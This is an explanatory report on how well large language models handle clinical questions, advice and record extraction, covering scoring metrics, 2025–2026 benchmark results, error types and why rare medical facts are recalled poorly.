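# Reliability of large language models on specialised clinical knowledge: where errors concentrate and why expert-role prompts help only a little

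## Clinical tasks given to language models and how their answers are scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, including medical writing, and the same program can draft a letter, write software or discuss a rash. Doctors and patients ask these models medical questions, clinicians ask them for advice on particular cases, and researchers use them to turn written records into tables of data. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, do much of this work well, but they make more mistakes in some areas than in others. Users have looked for easy ways to prevent these mistakes, and the simplest is to begin the request with a sentence such as "You are an expert neurologist". Published tests of the mistakes and of this remedy differ in the task they set,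 the answers they count as right and the rest of the request, so their figures are hard to interpret without those details.

### From prompt to answer

A model's input, called a prompt, consists of an instruction and any text the user adds, such as a patient's record. The model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the next one. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* illustrates this with the word "bank", which has one meaning after a mention of a fisherman and another after a mention of a customer.

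One prompt can yield different answers on different runs because the program often draws at random from these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) set it to zero in *MedHELM*, a suite of 35 medical tests, to make the outputs repeatable.

Training determines the model's probabilities. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) each time it predicts badly. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

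A trained language model retains facts only as tendencies in its weights to make some words more likely than others. Its answers can therefore draw on two sources of information, the weights and the prompt. For example, the weights can supply the usual dose of a common drug, but only the prompt can supply a particular patient's potassium level from yesterday.

### Questions, advice and extraction

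The simplest task is answering a medical question. Some questions involve no particular patient, such as "Below what age does a father's heart attack count as early, when a doctor judges his children's risk?" The conventional answer is 55. Examination questions often put the fact being tested into a short case description. Bedi and colleagues reproduce one about a six-year-old boy with diarrhoea and a packet of parasite eggs in his stools, followed by a choice of four drugs. The description contains all the relevant information, and only one of the lettered options is correct.

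Advising on a described patient requires more than answering a knowledge question. The model has to work out which details matter, notice when an important one is missing, and fit general knowledge to the patient's age, illnesses and other drugs. Several answers may be acceptable. Bedi and colleagues, who catalogued 121 clinical tasks with the help of 29 clinicians, put both knowledge questions and patient-specific recommendations under "Clinical Decision Support". This report needs to separate them because a model may state a rule correctly and still apply it badly.

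Clinical feature extraction means turning the free text in a patient's record into defined fields, such as "history of heart attack: yes or no". *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of describing thyroid nodules from ultrasound reports and finding the largest recorded thickness of the carotid artery wall. The task usually requires less medical knowledge than giving advice does, but each value must come from the record and fit the field's definition.

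### One short note and one field

Suppose a doctor writes, "Denies chest pain; father had a heart attack at 50." The model has to fill in the field "history of heart attack", which refers to the patient.

A simple keyword search finds "had a heart attack" and enters "yes" for the patient, even though the phrase is family history about the father. *ConText*, an early rule-based program for such problems (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007), identified who had the condition as a separate feature. Words such as "father's" and "mother's" switched this feature from the patient to someone else.

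The word "denies" can mislead a program about what is negated. The doctor means it to cover only the chest pain, up to the semicolon. In Chapman and colleagues' method, a negation extends to the end of the sentence unless a word such as "but" ends it sooner, and this note has no such word. A program that follows that rule and treats the note as one sentence also negates the heart attack. It may then enter "no" for the patient, which is correct, but for the wrong reason. The same error would put a false "no" in a field for family history.

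PhenX Toolkit's *Family History of Heart Attack*, a standard research questionnaire, has such fields. It covers parents, siblings and children, allows "don't know" as well as yes and no, and sorts the age at the first attack into bands. The father in the note belongs in the "less than 55" band.

Many research datasets replace yes and no with finer labels. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of tests on clinical text, includes a task with six labels: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, and not associated with the patient. In the invented note, chest pain is "absent" and the heart attack is "not associated with the patient". *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) quotes real lines from the same kind of data. A man who "gets short of breath with one flight of stairs" has a conditional symptom, and when a painkiller is prescribed for use "p.r.n." (as needed)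 for pain, the pain is hypothetical.

The note does not state that the patient has never had a heart attack. If the field allows only yes or no, the missing information has to be entered as "no"; if it allows "not documented", that is the better value. Only the definition of the field can settle this, and registries write such rules down. Under the American College of Cardiology's *CPMI Coder Data Dictionary* (2025), coders who find no arrival time enter the earliest time at which the record places the patient at the hospital. The field also needs a rule for what counts as "history", such as whether to include a heart attack that began this morning. Chapman and colleagues set the cutoff at 14 days before the visit, a choice made for one application. Without a written rule, two careful readers can enter different values even though both have read the note correctly.

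### What the scores measure

Testers score a model by comparing its answers with reference answers, often called the "gold standard", which people have usually prepared. In an invented set of 100 records, five patients have had a heart attack and 95 have not. Program A enters "no" for every patient, while Program B reads the records and makes some mistakes.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
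| Heart attack, program enters "yes" | 0 | 4 |
| Heart attack, program enters "no" | 5 | 1 |
| No heart attack, program enters "yes" | 0 | 4 |
| No heart attack, program enters "no" | 95 | 91 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 96% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and it is the same for both programs. Program A answers "no heart attack" for every patient, so it misses every heart attack but still scores 95%, because 95 of the 100 patients did not have one.

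Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the program finds, which is none of five for A and four of five for B. Papers on language processing usually call this recall. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the program leaves unmarked, 91 of 95 for B. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive answers that are correct. B answered "yes" eight times and was right four times, so half of the patients it flagged do not belong in a study of heart attack survivors. Precision is undefined for A because it gave no positive answers. Precision also varies with how common the condition is, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out, while sensitivity and specificity stay broadly stable.

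Many papers combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For B that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62, much lower than 95%. Averages over many fields can also mislead, because a program that fills 19 fields perfectly and gets the twentieth wrong in every record still averages 95%.

Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference. This suits answers that are a single letter or number, but it can mark correct free text as wrong because the wording differs, as with "MI, 2019" and "myocardial infarction in 2019". Some tests apply exact match to a whole record, so one wrong field makes the entire record count as wrong. If a model fills each of 20 fields correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, only about 36% of records are entirely right.

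The reference answers have errors of their own. Inter-rater agreement measures how often two trained people give the same answer independently. Suppose two nurses read the 100 records and each marks five patients, but only three of these patients are the same. They agree on those three and on 93 negatives, which makes 96%. Most of that agreement would arise by luck, because two people who each marked five records at random would still agree about 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible beyond chance:

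kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The nurses' kappa of 0.58 means they disagree about who had a heart attack often enough that a model's score against either nurse deserves caution.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose Program B states 100% confidence in 80 of its 100 answers, all of them right, and 90% confidence in the other 20, of which 15 are right. Only 75% of the second group is right, so the program is overconfident there by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the groups, weighted by the number of answers in each, which here is 3 percentage points. With good calibration, a hospital can send doubtful answers to a person, and the model can abstain, or decline to answer, when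 its confidence is low.

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, "I don't know" gets no points, while a blind guess on a four-option question gets a quarter of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading pushes developers towards models that guess.

### Three kinds of error

A missing-knowledge error is a wrong answer that occurs because the model lacks the medical fact. For example, it might put the threshold for an early heart attack in a father at 45 instead of 55. In an application error, the model can state the relevant fact but misapplies it to the patient. It might correctly give the threshold as 55, then treat a father's heart attack at 50 as unremarkable when advising the patient in the invented note. A reading error is a wrong value extracted from a record that contains the right one, such as when the model lists the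 father's heart attack in the patient's own history.

These kinds of error overlap only partly with an older division that Kalai and colleagues describe. Researchers often sort hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, into intrinsic ones, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Reading errors resemble intrinsic hallucinations, and missing-knowledge errors resemble extrinsic ones. Application errors fit neither category very well, because a recommendation can be wrong for the patient even when every statement in the advice is true.

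It can be hard to tell which kind of error a wrong answer reflects. If the model's advice leaves out the family risk, the model may lack the threshold, may have it but fail to apply it, or may have missed the mention of the father. A tester can ask about the threshold and the family history in separate questions. Answering both correctly suggests an application error but does not prove one, because a model that produces a fact when asked directly may not produce it in a longer task, and its answers may differ between runs. Sometimes the fault lies in the test. Bedi and colleagues found that some reference answers in one of their tests drew on parts of the patient's record that the model had never been given.

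### What testers add to the prompt

The baseline prompt contains the task instructions without any role. The other prompts in the table add to it, and testers can combine them.

| Prompt | Form it might take for the heart attack field |
|---|---|
| Baseline | "Read the note. Has the patient ever had a heart attack? Answer yes or no." |
| Role | The baseline, with "You are an expert cardiologist" in front |
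| Worked examples | The baseline, after several other notes with their correct answers |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The baseline, with "Let's think step by step" at the end |
| Supplied documents | The baseline, with the registry's coding rules for the field |

A role prompt assigns the model an identity. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, notes that a role is also called a "persona" and that usage in the field is inconsistent. Whether a role makes clinical answers more accurate is a separate question from how it affects their style.

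Prompts that include worked examples are called few-shot prompts. The examples don't change the model's weights, and Schulhoff and colleagues warn that saying the model "learns" from them can mislead, since they may only clarify which task the user wants. One example that mentions a mother's stroke could show how to handle relatives' conditions without explaining the rule.

In step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning models already do this without being asked, so the instruction changes less for them than for older models. In retrieval, a search step finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Chen and colleagues mention guideline excerpts and hospital word lists as typical material.

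A fair test of any addition to a prompt keeps everything else the same, but published baseline prompts sometimes already include a role. The sample prompt that Bedi and colleagues print for their multiple-choice questions tells the model it is an assistant specialising in biomedical sciences. Replacing that role with "You are an expert physician" would compare two roles and so would not show the effect of adding one.

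## High test scores and the failures that remain in 2026

By the end of 2025, the best general-purpose models could correctly answer almost all questions like those in the United States medical licensing examination. Researchers usually test this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in that style. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 randomly chosen MedQA questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 96.2% right, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 94.6% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4%. The eight-question gap between GPT-5 and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

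MedQA is therefore close to saturated: the top models score too near the maximum for the test to rank them. A score near 100% can also overstate what a model knows. Vishwanath and colleagues warn that developers may have accidentally included the questions in their training data, in which case a model may partly be recalling the answers. The lettered options also help models score higher. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) cites earlier work in which scores dropped when testers changed or removed familiar options.

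### General models against products for doctors

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial question-answering products built for medicine, rely heavily on retrieval. OpenEvidence has reported a score of 100% on licensing-style questions. When Vishwanath and colleagues typed their 500 MedQA questions into its website in September 2025, it got 89.6% right. UpToDate Expert AI got 88.4% two months later.

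The gap was wider on 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria agreed by doctors. GPT-5 scored 97.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.7%, against 75.2% for UpToDate Expert AI and 74.3% for OpenEvidence. The two products were weaker on completeness, communication and attention to context. Retrieval may have made their answers worse, which can happen when the search finds the wrong text or the model uses it badly, or the general models may be stronger. Vishwanath and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not know how the companies had built the products.

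The HealthBench result may overstate GPT-5's performance, because OpenAI created the test and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. A later round of the comparison used questions from a different source. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the researchers put 100 physicians' questions about diagnosis, treatment, drugs and guidelines to both medical products and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Graders scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and the three general models again did better. A medical product with its own document search therefore did not necessarily give better answers than a general model.

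### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, made from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. It has 525 cases, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*. About a third of the cases come from "red teaming", in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* explains.

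For each case, doctors wrote a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, and a language model checks the reply against it. For example, a rubric for a question about taking ibuprofen with an antidepressant might give five points for naming the risk of stomach bleeding, three for suggesting paracetamol instead and two for asking about past ulcers. A reply that names only the bleeding risk would score 50%, even if everything in it is true. A score of 60% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the answers are wrong.

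Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the test, also had physicians from the relevant specialty answer every case, with unlimited time and web access. The physicians scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's workspace for medical staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a newer model, gives later scores.

| At the test's launch, April 2026 | Score | At the launch of GPT-6 Astra | Score |
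|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | | |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 | | |

In the April results, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored within about two points of one another, but GPT-5.4 gained 11 points when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The system OpenAI built around the model changed the score more than two model updates did.

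For the later scores, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, graded the answers with GPT-5.4 and took each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. It also adjusted the scores for length, because longer replies can earn more points. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a case, Claude Opus 5 answered instead, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. The April scores may have been produced with different settings, so the rise from 59.0 to 63.4 is not a reliable measure of progress.

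Becker's points out in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that OpenAI tested its own models on a benchmark it built. That is a reason for caution about small differences between companies, but less reason to doubt that the models beat the physicians on these rubrics, since Claude Fable 5 did so by 17 points in a test run by a competitor. The physicians' score still doesn't measure how well doctors treat patients. A doctor who writes a short answer loses points for each item left out, including items the doctor knows.

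Less expensive models now score well too. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, available to free users since May 2026, scores close to the company's frontier models on a combination of health tests.

### OpenAI's tests on record-system tasks

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced new tools for hospitals and clinics. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* lists improved clinical answers, links to other medical software, and "computer-use agents", which are models that operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. In an example from OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), an agent finds the details an insurer needs in a patient's record and enters them on the insurer's website to request approval for an MRI scan.

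Physicians designed an evaluation around the messages in a record system's inbox. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, describes one task in which GPT-6 Astra had to read a child's fracture notes and recorded weights, draft ibuprofen dosing instructions and cast care advice for the caregiver, and prepare a separate note for the chart. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned so that a clinician could check both.

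Reviewers rated the model's work clinically safe on 99% of 325 tasks, and physicians called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments. These tasks resemble everyday clinical work much more closely than an examination does, and they require the model to find facts in a long record. But 1% of 325 is about three tasks, and three failures are compatible with a true failure rate between 0.3% and 2.7%. The tasks were also simulations, and the rating covers drafts that a clinician still has to approve.

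Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report much less favourable figures for medical advice. The figures come from NOHARM, a study of 100 clinical cases with a benchmark developed by 29 other physicians, all board-certified. The share of responses with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The difference from OpenAI's results may not be mainly due to GPT-5.5 being older than GPT-6 Astra. NOHARM covers advice on cases, whereas OpenAI's evaluation covers office work on a record, and each group of physicians made its own judgement of what counts as dangerous. NOHARM measured only potential harm and did not follow patients to see whether anyone was harmed.

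### Cases chosen to defeat pattern matching

Sharma and colleagues built ClinEdge from 32 real cases, most of them orthopaedic. They accepted a case only if it had a feature that experienced doctors expect to defeat pattern matching, such as an easily missed finding or a history that conflicts with the X-ray. All but one of the cases depend on or come with an image. The reference answer is what happened to the patient, including what surgeons found if they operated.

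The testers entered each case once, in a new conversation, into the public versions of seven systems: ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity Sonar 2.0, DeepSeek Vision and Sarvam 105B. They chose the highest reasoning setting and added no role or other framing. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed every grade. A system passed a multiple-choice case only if it read the image correctly and chose the right option.

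The systems passed 47 of the 224 evaluations, or 21%. Copilot and Sarvam did best with eight cases each, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek passed five each, a difference too small to support a ranking. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.2% to 26.8% for the overall pass rate. The true uncertainty is larger, because this interval treats the 224 results as independent, even though the systems often failed the same cases and six of the patients appear twice.

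In one of the published cases, a 73-year-old woman had a painful, swollen knee after falling three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but from the same X-ray, some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the implant, which the graders considered unnecessary. On another X-ray, all seven systems missed a second fracture.

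Sharma and colleagues usually traced a wrong treatment plan to something the system had misread or left out earlier. ClinEdge is therefore mainly evidence about reading images and is less informative about text-only models. The one case without an image is more relevant to them. Its text describes symptoms that sound alarming but are harmless, and includes the explanation. Six of the seven systems still recommended tests for serious disease. They had all the information they needed, so this looks like an application error.

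#### Options, repeated runs and second opinions

Six patients appear twice, so each system saw the same patient and image once with lettered options and once without. In 16 of the 42 pairs of answers, the system passed one version and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format changed the result, but part of this could be ordinary variation between runs. They ran each version only once, and they report elsewhere that the same system sometimes answered the same case differently on another date. The changes also went in both directions, ten one way and six the other, as random variation would tend to produce.

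The results for one pair of questions are harder to attribute to chance. All seven systems passed a case about a patient's neck when they could answer freely, but only one passed when it had to choose an option. Judging by the grading notes, this may be because a free answer can pass by mentioning every reasonable treatment, while a multiple-choice question requires the system to choose one. Options can also help, as in a case with several injuries where four systems chose correctly from the list but only two gave an acceptable free answer. The others missed a fracture or failed to diagnose the injury.

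In another case, the history was designed to contradict the X-ray. All seven systems chose the correct answer, but three misread the image. Scoring only the answer choices would have given 100%, compared with 57% when graders also checked how the systems read the X-ray.

People often ask a second chatbot to check the first. On average, two systems either both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, while independent systems with the same pass rates would do so 66.8% of the time. This gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.23, which is modest agreement across all the cases. The wrong answers overlapped much more. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weak evidence that either is right on such a case.

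None of the systems expressed uncertainty, asked for a better image or declined to answer in any case it got wrong, so a user could not have identified the wrong answers by their tone.

ClinEdge has no comparison group of doctors, so it can't show how many of these cases a human specialist would miss. Its creators may also sell evaluations on the 28 cases they kept private, which gives them a financial interest in the test being hard for models.

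### Mistakes that models repeat

*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) collected errors on a larger scale by automating most of the work. One language model played a patient, another played a doctor, and two model judges marked the doctor's mistakes. In one conversation, the model doctor suggested an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the gut.

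Another model then turned each mistake into a single message from a patient, written to provoke the same error. Proniakin and colleagues sent the messages to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept a message if either model repeated the mistake. When both answered well, the procedure could produce a harder version and test that. At least one of the two models repeated 3,390 of the 7,010 mistakes.

At least one model repeated 74.1% of the mistakes about patient safety and urgency and 66.2% of those about contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment), but only 35.8% of those categorised as medical knowledge. This would fit with models usually having the facts but failing to act on them. The evidence is weak, however, because a language model assigned the categories and many mistakes could have gone into more than one.

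Medical experts examined 299 of the messages and confirmed 211 distinct ones as valid. Proniakin and colleagues tested 12 models on this set, called MedMistake-Bench. GPT-5.2 did best with 53% correct, ahead of GPT-5 with 44% and GPT-5.1 with 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 32%, Claude Opus 4.5 28% and Mistral Large 13%. A language model graded the answers and gave no partial credit. Some criteria also seem too strict for a single reply. Several require a full suicide risk assessment, which a doctor would do over several exchanges with the patient.

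### Outdated models and selected cases

Studies of failure are often criticised for testing old models, and this partly applies to MedMistake, whose 12 models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer versions were already doing better in some areas when the study appeared. GPT-5.1 answered 53% of questions about heart safety correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 83%.

The objection is weaker against ClinEdge, which tested two models that did very well on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on that benchmark and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, both far above the physicians' 43.7, yet they passed only 5 and 7 of the 32 ClinEdge cases. (The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the ChatGPT app differs slightly from the one OpenAI tested.) A model can therefore score high on one medical test and fail often on another. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer and was not in the study, may do better on these cases, but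 its lead of about three points over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional is not evidence of how well it reads X-rays.

Testers picked these cases because models fail on them, which limits what the percentages mean. Suppose two models each answer 95% of ordinary questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A tester keeps only the questions that at least one of them gets wrong, which is 9.75% of the total. Each model is wrong on 5% of all questions, so it is wrong on 5/9.75, or 51%, of those the tester kept. Both models therefore score 49% on the new test, even though they still answer 95% of ordinary questions correctly.

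Proniakin and colleagues selected their questions this way and acknowledge the resulting bias. They suggest the bias may explain the low score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models used for the selection. Sharma and colleagues also warn against reading their failure rates as everyday error rates. Such studies can show that a type of failure exists and how systems behave when it happens, but not how often it occurs in a clinic.

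The same limit applies to HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 and physicians scored 43.7. OpenAI filled it with hard conversations and deliberate attempts to cause failure, so neither score measures performance on everyday questions. To estimate an everyday error rate, testers would have to draw cases at random from the work the model is meant to do.

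## Rare and specialised medical facts

Language models recall a medical fact less reliably when few training documents mention it. Researchers call such facts long-tail knowledge, because a graph of how often each fact appears has a long tail of rare ones. Medicine has many rare facts, such as the gene behind an unusual syndrome or the dose of a seldom-used drug. A licensing examination tests few of them, so a model can score above 95% and still not know many of them.

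### How a model loses a rare fact

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of earlier research, traces the problem from pre-training through to answering. During pre-training, a fact that appears in 100,000 documents leads to 100,000 adjustments to the weights in roughly the same direction, while one that appears in three documents leads to only three, which training on later documents can overwrite.

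Pre-training also favours predictions that are right on average. A model that has seen little text about a rare form of anaemia can lower its expected error by predicting what is usually written about anaemia, for example that iron tablets treat it. This answer reads fluently but is wrong for a patient whose anaemia is not caused by iron deficiency.

Unusual names add to the difficulty because the program that divides text into tokens breaks them into several fragments, while keeping common English words whole. This makes it harder for the model to link facts to the name. Models also store more features than they have separate dimensions for, so features overlap, and the interference affects rare features most.

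Post-training can also make a model hedge or decline when a question is obscure. When the model writes its answer, many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing one at random, which may remove the right token for a rare fact. Badhe and colleagues gathered these mechanisms from separate studies, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

A model sometimes fails to produce a fact that its weights contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) covers 4 million responses from 13 models. By its measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark but often failed to recall them. This happened most with rare facts and reversed questions. A model might name the gene when asked about a syndrome but fail to name the syndrome when asked about the gene. Models recalled many of these facts when they reasoned before answering. One wrong answer about a rare disease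 is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

### The share of facts seen only once

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors for one simplified kind of knowledge, which they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from many possible ones, so no pattern connects the answers. They use birthdays as an example, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next person's.

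Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose fact occurs exactly once, is then 20%. A statistical method devised by Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement would be about someone who has not yet appeared, which is therefore also 20%.

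If users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, about 20% of the questions will concern a birthday that the model has never seen. A base model (a model after pre-training but before post-training) has learned to imitate its training text, which gives dates and seldom says "I don't know". It therefore guesses one of 365 dates and is nearly always wrong. These errors occur on the unseen birthdays, and the birthdays that appear once in the training text are used only to estimate how many are unseen.

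The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In the example, s is 0.20, m is 364 and N is 100 million, so the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model therefore errs on at least 18% of the questions. With only a million training examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. For questions with four options, m is 3 and the second term alone is 0.67, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

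The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that facts are arbitrary, which matters more for medicine because many medical facts follow patterns. A model can infer that a drug ending in "-pril" probably lowers blood pressure, even if its training text never mentioned that drug. The link between a rare syndrome and its gene is more arbitrary, like a person's birthday, and harder to infer. Kalai and Vempala gave an earlier version of the proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and noted that the limit might also not apply when one document contains several facts.

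Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of once-seen facts. They also deliberately made the models less well calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the false statements. This fits the formula, where a larger δ lowers the limit. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) adds that developers can estimate the rate of false statements from simple counts of the training data if the model is well calibrated.

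The limit applies only to base models, but doctors and patients use post-trained models. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and retrieval can put a missing fact into the prompt. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers only from a fixed list, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. A 20% singleton rate is therefore a reason to expect errors on rare facts, but it does not predict how often a finished product will be wrong.

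### Four rankings of specialties

If rarity were the main cause of errors, models should do worst in the specialties with the least written about them. Four recent tests report results by specialty.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 text-only cases from two English and two Chinese online medical communities, all taken from discussions in which a verified physician had replied. A model turned each physician's advice into a rubric, and GPT-4.1 used these rubrics to grade 38 models. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. Two physicians checked the grading on 50 cases, and their scores correlated only moderately with GPT-4.1's, at 0.54.

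Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient and request tests, for which it receives the original results, including images. It must give a diagnosis within 50 turns, and a partly correct one counts as a success. Success rates for the seven models ranged from 21.9% for the small Ministral 8B to 54.4% for GLM 5.3 Flash.

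In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,552 questions from Spain's residency entrance examination, the MIR. A hospital can download open models and run them on its own computers. The four tested had between 8 and 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), much smaller than frontier models. The specialty results cover 589 questions in 18 fields, with 10 to 119 questions in each.

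*Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (Zhu, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on examination questions and cases from 19 areas of children's medicine. Every prompt began with "You are a pediatrician with extensive clinical knowledge". The Spanish prompts also gave the model a role, that of an examination candidate, so neither test shows how the models would do without one.

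| Test | Task | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Written advice, text only | Gastroenterology and hepatology (375 cases); emergency medicine | Dentistry and oral surgery; paediatric surgery; allergy and immunology |
| Ravenda and colleagues | Diagnosis through a simulated consultation, with images | Obstetrics and gynaecology, 58.0% (17 cases); endocrinology, 51.6% (35); psychiatry, 51.3% (18) | Pulmonology, 26.9% (55 cases); surgery, 29.0% (28); dermatology, 31.6% (17); rheumatology, 32.5% (79) |
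| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Four-option examination questions | Orthopaedics, 80–85% for the three larger models | Radiology and nuclear medicine, the hardest field for three of the four models |
| Zhu and colleagues | Examination questions in paediatrics | Child health and development, 88.33%; respiratory medicine, 73.08% | Oncology surgery, 0.00%; cardiovascular disease, 4.17% |

Yan and colleagues suggest that models do better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine because the training data contain more about common conditions. This is plausible, but they did not measure the training data. Their cases also came from questions people asked online, so the questions may have been harder in some fields than in others. Gastroenterology, urology and psychiatry account for 790 of the cases, which leaves an average of about 56 for each of the other 35 specialties.

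#### Respiratory medicine

Respiratory medicine is one of the easier fields in the paediatric test and the hardest in *Hx2Dx*. Much has been written about the field, so its last place in *Hx2Dx* suggests that rarity in the training text does not determine the results.

Zhu and colleagues' examination questions supply the relevant facts, whereas the models Ravenda and colleagues tested had to find them, in cases that the journal had often chosen because they were unusual. Ravenda and colleagues note that the decisive evidence in lung disease often comes from scans, breathing tests or a patient's exposures at work, which a model must identify as relevant and ask about.

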